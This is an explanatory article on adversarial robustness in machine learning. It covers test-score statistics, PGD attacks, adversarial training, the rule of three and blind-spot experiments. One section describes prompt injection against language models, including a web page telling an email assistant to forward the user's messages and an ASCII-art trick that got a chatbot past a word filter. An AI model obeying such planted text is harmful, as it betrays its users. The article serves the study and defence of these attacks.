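# Robustness to unseen adversarial attacks, and what train and test splits can show about it

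## Data splits, adversarial examples and attacks: the basic ideas

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace concern about such inputs to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and research on spam filters in 2004. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute these inputs. Image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, are the source of much of the field's vocabulary and still the easiest place to learn it.

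### What a test score estimates

A developer splits a dataset, a finite collection of inputs with their correct labels, into a training set and a test set. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the model makes few errors on the training set. The developer keeps the test set aside until training is over, then uses it to score the model. A score on the training set would mean little, because a large model can memorize every training example and still be guessing on everything else. Developers usually set aside a third piece, the validation set, for choosing between versions of the model, so that the test set doesn't influence the choice.

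The data distribution is the set of probabilities with which inputs occur in the setting where people use the model. For a classifier that reads traffic signs in a car, it covers every scene the camera will photograph, weighted by how often each occurs, so clean stop signs in daylight get much more weight than ones half buried in snow. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly. The developer has, say, 50,000 photographs, often from a slightly different setting. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) gives the example of a system trained on curated photos, which may score well on other curated photos and badly on casual phone pictures.

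The dataset and the distribution are connected by the assumption that all training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (IID). "Identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same distribution. "Independent" means that drawing one example does not change the odds for the next. Ten consecutive video frames of one stop sign are not independent, since the first frame shows most of what is in the other nine. According to *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, without this assumption or a milder one we can conclude nothing about how a model will do on new data.

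Under IID, testing a finished classifier works like polling. The test error on n examples is

$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) \neq y_i\right]$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's label for input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct label, and the bracket counts 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this figure is the average error over the whole distribution, and its standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* turns that into sample sizes. With 2,500 test examples, one standard deviation is one percentage point. With 10,000, two standard deviations fit into the same point, which gives about 95% confidence that the estimate is that close. A stricter bound, valid for finite samples, asks for roughly 15,000.

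The arithmetic holds for a classifier that its developer chose without looking at the test set. Someone who tests, adjusts and tests again on the same examples gradually fits the model to them. Language models train on huge crawls of the web, and evaluators don't know what training data a model saw, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out, so they can't be sure the test examples were kept out of training. Even an accurate average doesn't show how a model performs on inputs that someone selects because the model gets them wrong.

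### Adversarial examples

The image results start with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which also introduced the term "adversarial examples". The researchers took an image x that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network output a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimizer. They found adversarial examples for every network and sample they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labeled a series of pictures correctly, but labeled them all "ostrich" after barely visible changes.

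Their figures for handwritten digits show that this has little to do with ordinary noise. Three networks had test errors between 1.5% and 1.9%. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 to 0.086, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, reduced their accuracy on the training images to zero. With random noise of size 0.1, which is larger, the same networks misclassified no more than 0.8% of those images. The damage comes from the direction of the change, which has to be found by a search. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) noted that linear classifiers have the same problem, so it is not specific to deep networks.

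The term has since come to be used in two senses. Much theoretical work keeps the original one, a natural input plus a very small perturbation; *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent example. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers a wider sense, in which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. The change doesn't have to be small, there doesn't have to be an original image, and the input counts even if the attack fails. The wider sense is more useful for thinking about unseen attacks, because attackers aren't limited to small changes.

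### Threat models and the number 8/255

An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples. Before testing a system against an attack, a tester has to define a threat model, which sets out what the attacker may change, what they know and what resources they can use. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, including its parameters and any defenses, from black-box attackers, who can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. The limit on resources is often a number of queries, and recent black-box attacks on image classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000.

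The perturbation set contains all the altered versions of an input that the threat model allows the attacker to use. For images, it is usually a norm ball, which contains every image within a distance ε of the original. A norm measures the size of a change. The most common choice, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any pixel value.

Computers store each pixel value as a level from 0 to 255, and a color pixel has three values, for red, green and blue. A limit of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8 levels, so a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The picture looks the same to a person, but the ball, which is the set of all images within the limit, is too large to test completely. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, has 3,072 values with up to 17 options each, so its ball can contain a number of images that is about 3,780 digits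 long.

Goodfellow calls norm balls a "toy game", a research tool and not a model of real attackers. They are useful because a tester who scores a model on new inputs needs correct labels for them, and a small change to an image leaves its original label correct. An image within 8 levels of a stop sign, for example, is still a stop sign. The limit has to be tight enough that the label stays correct. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform gray square, which no classifier can label correctly.

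### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search a norm ball when the attacker has the model. It uses the loss, a number that is high when the model puts little weight on the correct label, and the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The version that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 levels, runs as follows.

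1. Start from a random point in the ball, by shifting each pixel value by some amount between −8 and +8.
2. Run the model on this image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each pixel value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: pull any value that has drifted more than 8 levels from the original back to the limit, and any value outside 0 to 255 back into range.
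5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, seven times in all, and give the final image to the model.

In symbols, with step size α, perturbation set S, parameters θ and Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

For example, the random shift might move a pixel value from 100 to 103. If the gradient keeps pointing up, the next steps take the value to 105, 107 and then 109, which is over the limit, so the projection returns it to 108. The method is called "descent" even though it climbs the loss, because it descends the negative of the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less compute, takes a single step of the full size ε.

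### Adversarial training

The same search can serve the defender. In adversarial training the model learns from adversarial examples that the developer generates while training is under way. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

It reads best from the inside out. For one input x with label y, the attacker picks the allowed change δ that makes the loss as large as possible. The expectation averages these worst cases over the data distribution D. The developer then looks for the parameters θ that make the average as small as possible. In practice a batch of training images stands in for the distribution and PGD for the maximum. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, gives the resulting update:

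$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{m}\left(g_1 + \dots + g_m\right), \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

Here m is the number of images in the batch, η the learning rate (which sets the size of each step), and $\delta_i$ the change that the attack found for image i. This is ordinary training, except that the developer replaces each clean image with an attacked one, recomputed against the current parameters at every step. An attack with seven PGD steps adds seven gradient computations per batch. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on them with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

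The formula is attractive because it does not name an attack. If the inner maximum were small for every input, no change within S would fool the model, no matter how the change was found. But training uses only PGD's approximation to that maximum. To support the approximation, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better, but conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. A weak approximation is not enough. When they trained with FGSM at a large ε, the network overfitted to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

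### Computing robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the tester runs a stated attack on each one separately. When an attack has several random starts, an input counts as misclassified if even one start succeeds. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack makes the model fail.

One model has as many robust accuracies as there are attacks. These are figures that Mądry and colleagues reported for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, all with a limit of 8 levels:

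| Attack | Model the attacker computes gradients on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy with normal training only | 86.0% |

The same network has lower accuracy against 20 steps than against 7 because the longer search found adversarial examples that the shorter one missed. So 45.8% is only an upper bound on the share of test images with no adversarial example anywhere in the ball. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that the output stays the same for every input in a stated region. The last two rows show how much the attacker's knowledge matters, and why reporting 86.0% accuracy "under PGD" would be misleading without saying which network's gradients the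 attack used.

### Prompt injection, detectors and adaptive attacks

Language models can also be attacked through prompt injection, which is text planted in material the model reads in order to redirect what it does. For example, a line in a web page might tell an email assistant to forward the user's messages. Vassilev and colleagues call the injection indirect when the attacker controls an outside source like this, and direct when the attacker is the user typing the prompt. Text has no pixel levels, so a norm ball is little help in defining which attacks to test. In one attack they describe, a chatbot that correctly censored a forbidden word gave out harmful information when the word was drawn as a picture out of keyboard characters. Testers therefore tend to report an attack success rate, along with where the attacker may write and how many tries are allowed.

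A common defense is a detector, a separate model or rule that inspects each input and flags suspected attacks. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Even at 1%, a detector on a service that receives 100,000 harmless messages a day flags 1,000 of them. If the service also receives 100 attacks that day and the detector catches them all, only one flag in eleven is correct.

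It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. A static attack set is a collection of past attacks that testers reuse without change against new models. The defender can study and train on it, and Goodfellow observes that the defender then usually wins. In an adaptive attack, the attacker moves second and designs or tunes the attack to get around the particular defense under test. Goodfellow calls this version extremely difficult for the defender, and the main reason the problem remains unsolved.

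### Two senses of "unseen"

An unseen attack (some papers say "unforeseen") is one whose form the developer did not use, or did not know about, when training the model and designing its defense. The term covers two different situations, which need different tests.

One kind of unseen attack alters familiar inputs in a new way. For example, a model trained against 8-level pixel changes might be given a rotated picture, or a stop sign with stickers on it. Often the alteration belongs to a different attack family, a group of attacks that change inputs in the same general way. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without computing any gradients. This kind of unseen attack is comparatively easy to test for, since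 the correct label carries over from the original and the tester can apply the new alteration to an existing test set.

The other is an input unlike anything in either set. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a state-of-the-art vision model returned a single tag, "material". The photograph was new, not an altered test image, so norm balls around test images are irrelevant to the result. People have to find and label such inputs, because running an attack on the test set cannot produce them. This work is slow, and the right label is not always clear. Goodfellow's family could tell that the bag held fruit, but apple was only their best guess.

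## What a good test score leaves open

A model that makes no mistakes in 10,000 tests looks safe, and its developer will be tempted to call it safe. A claim about inputs nobody has tested needs more than that score, because four gaps lie in between:

- The sampling gap, between the test examples and the distribution they came from.
- The deployment gap, between that distribution and the one the model meets in use.
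- The attacker gap, between inputs that occur naturally and inputs that someone picks.
- The search gap, between the adversarial examples an attack found and all those that exist.

More test data of the same kind narrows only the sampling gap.

### The sampling gap

Take a model that fails on a random input from the test distribution with probability p. It gets through n independent tests without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean run, statisticians set this probability to 5% and solve for p, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* does for small medical trials:

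$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 10,000 tests the bound is about 3 in 10,000, so a model with a perfect score could still fail about 300 times in a million uses. The true failure rate may be far lower, or zero. The 95% confidence means only that if the true rate were above the bound, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance.

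Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient had a bad reaction, and warns reviewers not to conclude from such a trial that the treatment doesn't cause the reaction.

The bound matters more for language models because people use them so heavily. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). At a billion queries a day, 3 failures in 10,000 would come to 300,000 failures daily. This can happen even if the test queries are a fair sample of what users send.

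*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety benchmarks, which are sets of prompts meant to draw harmful output from a language model. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If a model produces nothing harmful on any of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful output is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of passing AdvBench without a failure. A benchmark would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

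These figures hold only if the tests are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. Suppose 10,000 prompts come from 400 templates with 25 variants each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4. That leaves an effective sample of about 2,900 and raises the bound on the failure rate from 3 in 10,000 to about 10 in 10,000. Kaur treats this correction as a rough approximation, but any positive correlation makes a model that sometimes fails more likely to pass every test.

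Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one correct answer doesn't show that the next answer to the same prompt will be correct. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. For these models, the estimated probability of answering all four variants correctly four times each (16 answers) averaged 85.8%. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, that probability would be about 61%. So some questions produce many more errors than others. Most users will rarely meet those questions, but someone who looks for them can use them repeatedly.

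### The deployment gap

The 3/n bound applies only to the distribution that the test examples came from. Even a careful attempt to sample the same distribution twice can fail. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, depending on the model. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the old test sets were still a good guide to which model was better, but they overstated how accurate each model would be on the newly collected images.

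Changes that people barely notice can do much more damage. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an image classifier they had trained on noisy pictures. It got 57% right when they added strong random noise to ImageNet photographs in the computer's memory. JPEG compression alone, with no attacker involved, reduced this to 10% on the public version of the same benchmark, which stores the noisy pictures as JPEG files.

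A clean test can in principle be arbitrarily misleading. Kaur describes a hypothetical model that fails on every input in some region, where the region has almost no weight in the test distribution but makes up nearly everything users send. The model passes the test and then fails for nearly every user. To rule this out, a developer needs evidence connecting the test distribution to the inputs users send, such as a check for blind spots in the training and test data.

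That evidence is thin for language models. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real messages. This only shows that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use. They may well resemble what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

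More elaborate ways of splitting the data don't show how a model will handle unseen attacks either. In k-fold cross-validation, a developer divides the data into k parts and trains the model k times, each time testing it on the part left out. Bootstrapping instead draws many random samples from the same data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli point out in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014) that both methods assume stationarity, meaning that the data in use will follow the same distribution as the data collected during design. If it doesn't, scores can be similar across all the folds and still be a poor estimate of how the model will perform on later inputs.

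An adversary makes it especially doubtful that future inputs will resemble the test data. When a spam filter blocks certain words, spammers start misspelling them, so the filter causes its inputs to change. The designer can't predict how many attacks will come or what kind they will be. Biggio and colleagues therefore recommend a what-if analysis before release. The designer writes down an attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, builds training and test sets that reflect how that attacker would affect the data, and uses them to measure the classifier's performance. This improves on cross-validation, but the result covers only attackers the designer thought of.

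### The attacker gap

Suppose the developer does have the right distribution, and that all the inputs on which the model fails have a combined probability of one in a billion. The probability that 10,000 random tests hit this region even once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{10{,}000} \approx 10^{-5}$$

or 1 in 100,000. For ordinary users the model is nearly perfect. But an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random, and one point in the region is enough.

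In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used a simple problem to check whether an attacker can find errors that random testing misses. They took two spheres with the same center in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and trained a network to tell which sphere a point lies on. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. They then searched for errors using PGD with a projection that put each point back on its own sphere, so that every point tried was a valid input with a known label. The search still found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error found was on average 0.18 away from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

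A simpler network in the same study shows how errors can be this rare and still be easy to reach. It squares 500 coordinates of the point, multiplies each square by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the sum is above 1, it classifies the point as belonging to the outer sphere. It makes no errors if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 weights were outside that range. A random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so the bad weights average out, and the researchers estimated the error rate at about $10^{-20}$. But if a point on the inner sphere lies entirely along a direction whose weight is 1.2, the sum is 1.2 and the network misclassifies it. Random testing would almost never find this point. With an unlimited supply of new training points, the same network learned all 500 weights correctly, so errors of this kind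 are not inevitable.

Real attackers usually have even more freedom than this. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attackers by what they are able to submit, and looked for a real system to go with each type:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody could detect | No convincing case found |
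| A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing broadcast, cropped or refilmed to get past a copyright detector |
| Anything that looks normal to the people present | A disguise that gets a banned person past both cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries the attacker's content | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Anything at all | A fake face to unlock a stolen phone |

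The standard test in research, which makes small changes to a random test image, fits best into the first row. But a spammer can compose a picture from scratch, and someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it. Gilmer and colleagues also attacked a handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained. Nobody had broken this network within the ℓ∞ limit it was trained for. When Gilmer and colleagues changed the background pixels without any limit and left the digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries.

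All of these attackers break the "identical" half of the IID assumption, because their inputs come from a different distribution. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) argues that researchers have neglected attackers who break the "independent" half. These attackers can leave the inputs unaltered. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, they submit ordinary examples until the model gets one wrong, then submit that example repeatedly.

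With an error rate r, the first mistake takes 1/r tries on average. If the attacker has m tries in all, the error rate under attack is

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

Goodfellow gives the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 2% test error and an attacker with 10,000 tries. The attacker needs about 50 tries to find a mistake and then repeats it for the rest, so the classifier is wrong about 99.5% of the time. To keep the error rate under this attack down to 5%, the classifier would need a test error of about one in 10,000. In a long enough deployment, the same attack brings the error rate close to 100% for any classifier with a test error above zero.

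Adversarial training can make this worse, since it usually raises the error rate on clean images. An attacker would need about 21 tries against the normally trained version of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, but only 8 against the adversarially trained one. Robust accuracy doesn't capture this because it takes the worst change to each image but averages over random images, which is the wrong average if the attacker also chooses the image.

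Goodfellow suggests using models that keep changing after release. As a toy example, a model could store every input and refuse to classify any it has received before. This stops an attacker from simply repeating an input, but it also rejects legitimate repeats, such as the same email sent to two people. It fails completely against an attacker who has a copy of the model and collects thousands of different misclassified inputs in advance.

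How much repetition matters depends on what an attacker risks with each failed attempt. Someone who tests a face recognition system by walking up to a guarded door in odd glasses risks arrest each time. Uploading fake images to a website from anonymous accounts carries very little risk, and the attacker needs only one image to get past the detector. In the second case, a detector that is right 99% of the time could still be close to useless, and could even make the successful fake more believable.

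### The search gap

Since attackers search for errors, testers should search too. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes software agents that, on average, find their way through mazes as well as people do. Random testing almost never produced a maze on which an agent reliably failed, but searching for such mazes turned up several, some of them surprisingly simple. With other agents, searching found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find, if it found them at all.

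But the result of a search depends on how good the search was. A longer PGD run alone lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by about four points, and the drop can be far larger. Kohli and colleagues report that many models that look robust against weak attacks have essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers had shown by 2018 that a total of 18 published defenses were less robust than their inventors had reported.

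Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), distinguish testing from verification. Testing means running a system under several conditions and watching for defects. Verification means giving a convincing argument that the system will not misbehave under a very broad range of conditions. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Finding n inputs that cause failures shows that at least n exist, but security requires an upper bound on their number, which testing can't provide.

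The rule of three is consistent with this. It uses test results to put an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on how often random inputs from one distribution fail, but it doesn't limit how many failing inputs exist or how hard they are to find. A search could still find the second sphere network's errors, even though its failure rate was near $10^{-20}$, far below any bound that testing could establish.

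A failed attack is still some evidence of robustness. Kaur weighs that evidence by comparing how often the attack would succeed against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failure is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If it instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 1.5. These percentages are illustrative, and a tester who wants real ones has to run the attack on a model already known to have the weakness. Kaur also warns against counting every prompt in a campaign as a separate test. If an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, they count as one trial.

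### When an average failure rate is enough

Many users only need to know how often a model fails. Goodfellow and Papernot say that testing on natural inputs is sufficient for traditional uses of machine learning. If nobody is choosing inputs to cause trouble and each failure does about the same harm, an operator can multiply the number of queries by the failure rate to get the expected number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this for language models. At a rate of one in 10,000, a million queries should produce about 100 failures. The result also depends on what counts as a failure, and the paper gives separate estimates for harmful replies alone and for broader definitions, one of which also includes gibberish.

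A test run with no failures can be strong evidence about common failures. Suppose a model's rate of harmful output is either 1% or 0.5%, and it gets through 520 prompts without a failure. By Kaur's calculation, this multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by almost 14. If the two candidate rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the same result multiplies those odds by only 1.03. Critics are therefore wrong to dismiss benchmarks altogether, but a developer learns almost nothing from such a result about rare catastrophic failures.

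Optimizing a model for an attacker who rarely appears can also make it a worse choice than an undefended one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* compares three image classifiers, one undefended and two with different defenses. One defended model was a better choice than the undefended one only if the kind of attacker it was built for was present at least 7.1% of the time. The other was never the best choice. To make this comparison, a developer needs a rough idea of how often attacks will happen.

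That article includes two views of what test error means for security. The majority view is that a defense which increases test error should be assumed to make a system less secure. Goodfellow, a coauthor, dissents in a separate section, arguing that the volume of errors usually matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. There is some evidence for each view. The test set attack works faster against a model with more test errors, but in the sphere experiments, errors could still be found even though the region containing them was very small.

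Others object that nobody proves ordinary systems safe on all inputs either. Compilers have undefined behavior on some programs, and people fall for camouflage and disguises. Companies use malware detectors knowing that a determined attacker can get past them, because the detectors still stop unsophisticated attackers. Goodfellow and Papernot acknowledge that there may never be a fully robust machine learning model. Requiring proof on every input would rule out useful systems, so a developer has to make a narrower claim and name the inputs and attackers it covers. Certificates, too, typically cover only small neighborhoods around particular inputs.

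### What errors under random noise can predict

Random tests can reveal something about adversarial examples if the tester adds noise to the inputs. Ford and colleagues start with a linear classifier, whose errors all lie on the far side of a flat boundary. Add random noise to an image, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The distance d from the clean image to the nearest error is then

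$$d = -\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is much farther from the original, at $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.54$, because the noise moves all 3,072 pixel values at once. Only the part of that movement that points toward the boundary matters, and in 1% of cases this part exceeds 0.23. An attacker can move straight toward the boundary and skip the rest.

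Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. They measured the noise level that caused a 1% error rate on each image and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images were close to the linear prediction. They also tested several published defenses that other researchers had already broken, and none did better than an undefended model under noise. A noise test takes little compute and would have warned the inventors of these defenses early.

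Passing a noise test is much weaker evidence. The network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda picture "miniature poodle", and from that rate the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. A search for that label found an error at 0.189, and a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, about ten times closer than predicted. Conversely, the adversarially trained digit network became more robust to small changes without getting better under noise. Improvement under noise also doesn't guarantee improvement under other kinds of change. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, an adversarially trained network was 55% accurate and a normally trained one 86%, even though adversarial training had helped against noise.

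For the spheres, Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier's error rate limits the average distance to the nearest error. In 500 dimensions, if a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, that distance can be at most about 0.10. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten million, to one point in a billion, raises the limit only to about 0.27. Unlike points on a sphere, photographs don't fill their space evenly, and nobody has shown that such a tight limit applies to them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere results as a warning about geometry and concludes that they probably don't explain practical adversarial examples on their own.

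## Checking whether training and test data cover the inputs a model can meet

Photographs are unevenly distributed across the space of possible images, and any finite training set has very few examples from some regions of ordinary, valid inputs. Some of these regions are blind spots, where a model is still accurate but easy to attack. A test set from the same source also has few examples there, so blind spots barely affect the average score. Looking for them is one way to narrow the gap between test results and performance in deployment.

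### Accuracy at a point and robustness around it

A model classifies an image correctly if the image lies on the right side of its decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. It is robust within 8/255 if every image in the ball of that radius around the original also lies on that side. Adversarial training pushes the boundary out of the balls around training images. A new image far from all the training images may still get the right label, but nothing in training kept the boundary away from it.

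A classifier that makes no mistakes on clean inputs can still be vulnerable to small changes in them. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with points spread evenly over a cube, where each of the d coordinates runs from 0 to 1. If the label depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds one half, an attacker who can move every coordinate by up to ε can push a share of 2ε of the points across the boundary. If the label depends instead on whether the sum of all coordinates exceeds d/2, the small moves add up, and the share is at least $1 - 1/(4d\varepsilon^2)$. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and a limit of 8/255, the share is about 6% in the first case and at least 91.7% in the second, although clean accuracy is 100% in both.

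### Distance from the training data

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, tested whether attacks succeed more often on test images that are far from the training set. Distance in raw pixels is a poor guide, because moving a digit slightly to the left changes many pixels and nothing that matters. They compared features instead, meaning the numbers that an image produces in one of a network's later layers. The distance from a test image x to the training set is

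$$D(x, X_{\text{train}}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left\lVert h(x) - h(x_{(i)}) \right\rVert_2$$

where h(x) is the list of features and $x_{(i)}$ is the i-th nearest training image by the same measure. With k = 5, this is the average distance to the five nearest training images.

They grouped the test images by D and attacked the correctly classified ones in each group. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the network err, and counted it as a success if the change stayed within the limit used in training. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose with distance from the training data. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures), most test images were close to the training data and hard to attack, and the successes were concentrated among the distant ones. The trend was the same with features from a normally trained network,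 with k as high as 1,000, and on German traffic signs.

Zhang and colleagues also compared whole datasets. They compressed the image features to a few dimensions, then estimated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the training and test images. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical.

| | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack limit (pixels run from 0 to 1) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
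| Accuracy without attack | 86.1% | 98.2% | 87.0% |
| Attack success | 6.4% | 9.7% | 37.9% |
| Divergence, training to test | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.571 |
| Average normalized distance | 0.423 | 0.399 | 0.672 |

Robustness doesn't follow accuracy here, since Fashion-MNIST has the lowest accuracy and the lowest attack success. But there are only three datasets, each with its own attack limit. The limits can't explain why CIFAR-10 came out worst, because its attacker was allowed the smallest change. They could explain why attacks succeeded more often on MNIST than on Fashion-MNIST, because the MNIST attacker was allowed three times as much change. By average distance, MNIST is actually closer to its training data than Fashion-MNIST. The 37.9% success rate on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images is also somewhat low. It leaves a robust accuracy of about 54%, yet Zhang and colleagues note that PGD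 with 20 steps reduces this network to below 50%.

### The contrast experiment

To create blind-spot images on purpose, Zhang and colleagues changed the contrast and brightness of test images. With pixel values running from −0.5 to 0.5, they computed

$$x' = \alpha x + \beta$$

and then attacked x′ as if it were a new natural image. MNIST digits are white on black. On the more familiar scale from 0 to 1, α = 0.9 turns the black background from 0 to 0.05 and the white ink from 1 to 0.95. Adding β = 0.05 moves them to 0.10 and 1. People have no trouble reading the result, and neither did the adversarially trained network, which Mądry and colleagues had released.

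| α | β | Background | Accuracy | Attack success, limit 0.3 | Attack success, limit 0.3α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

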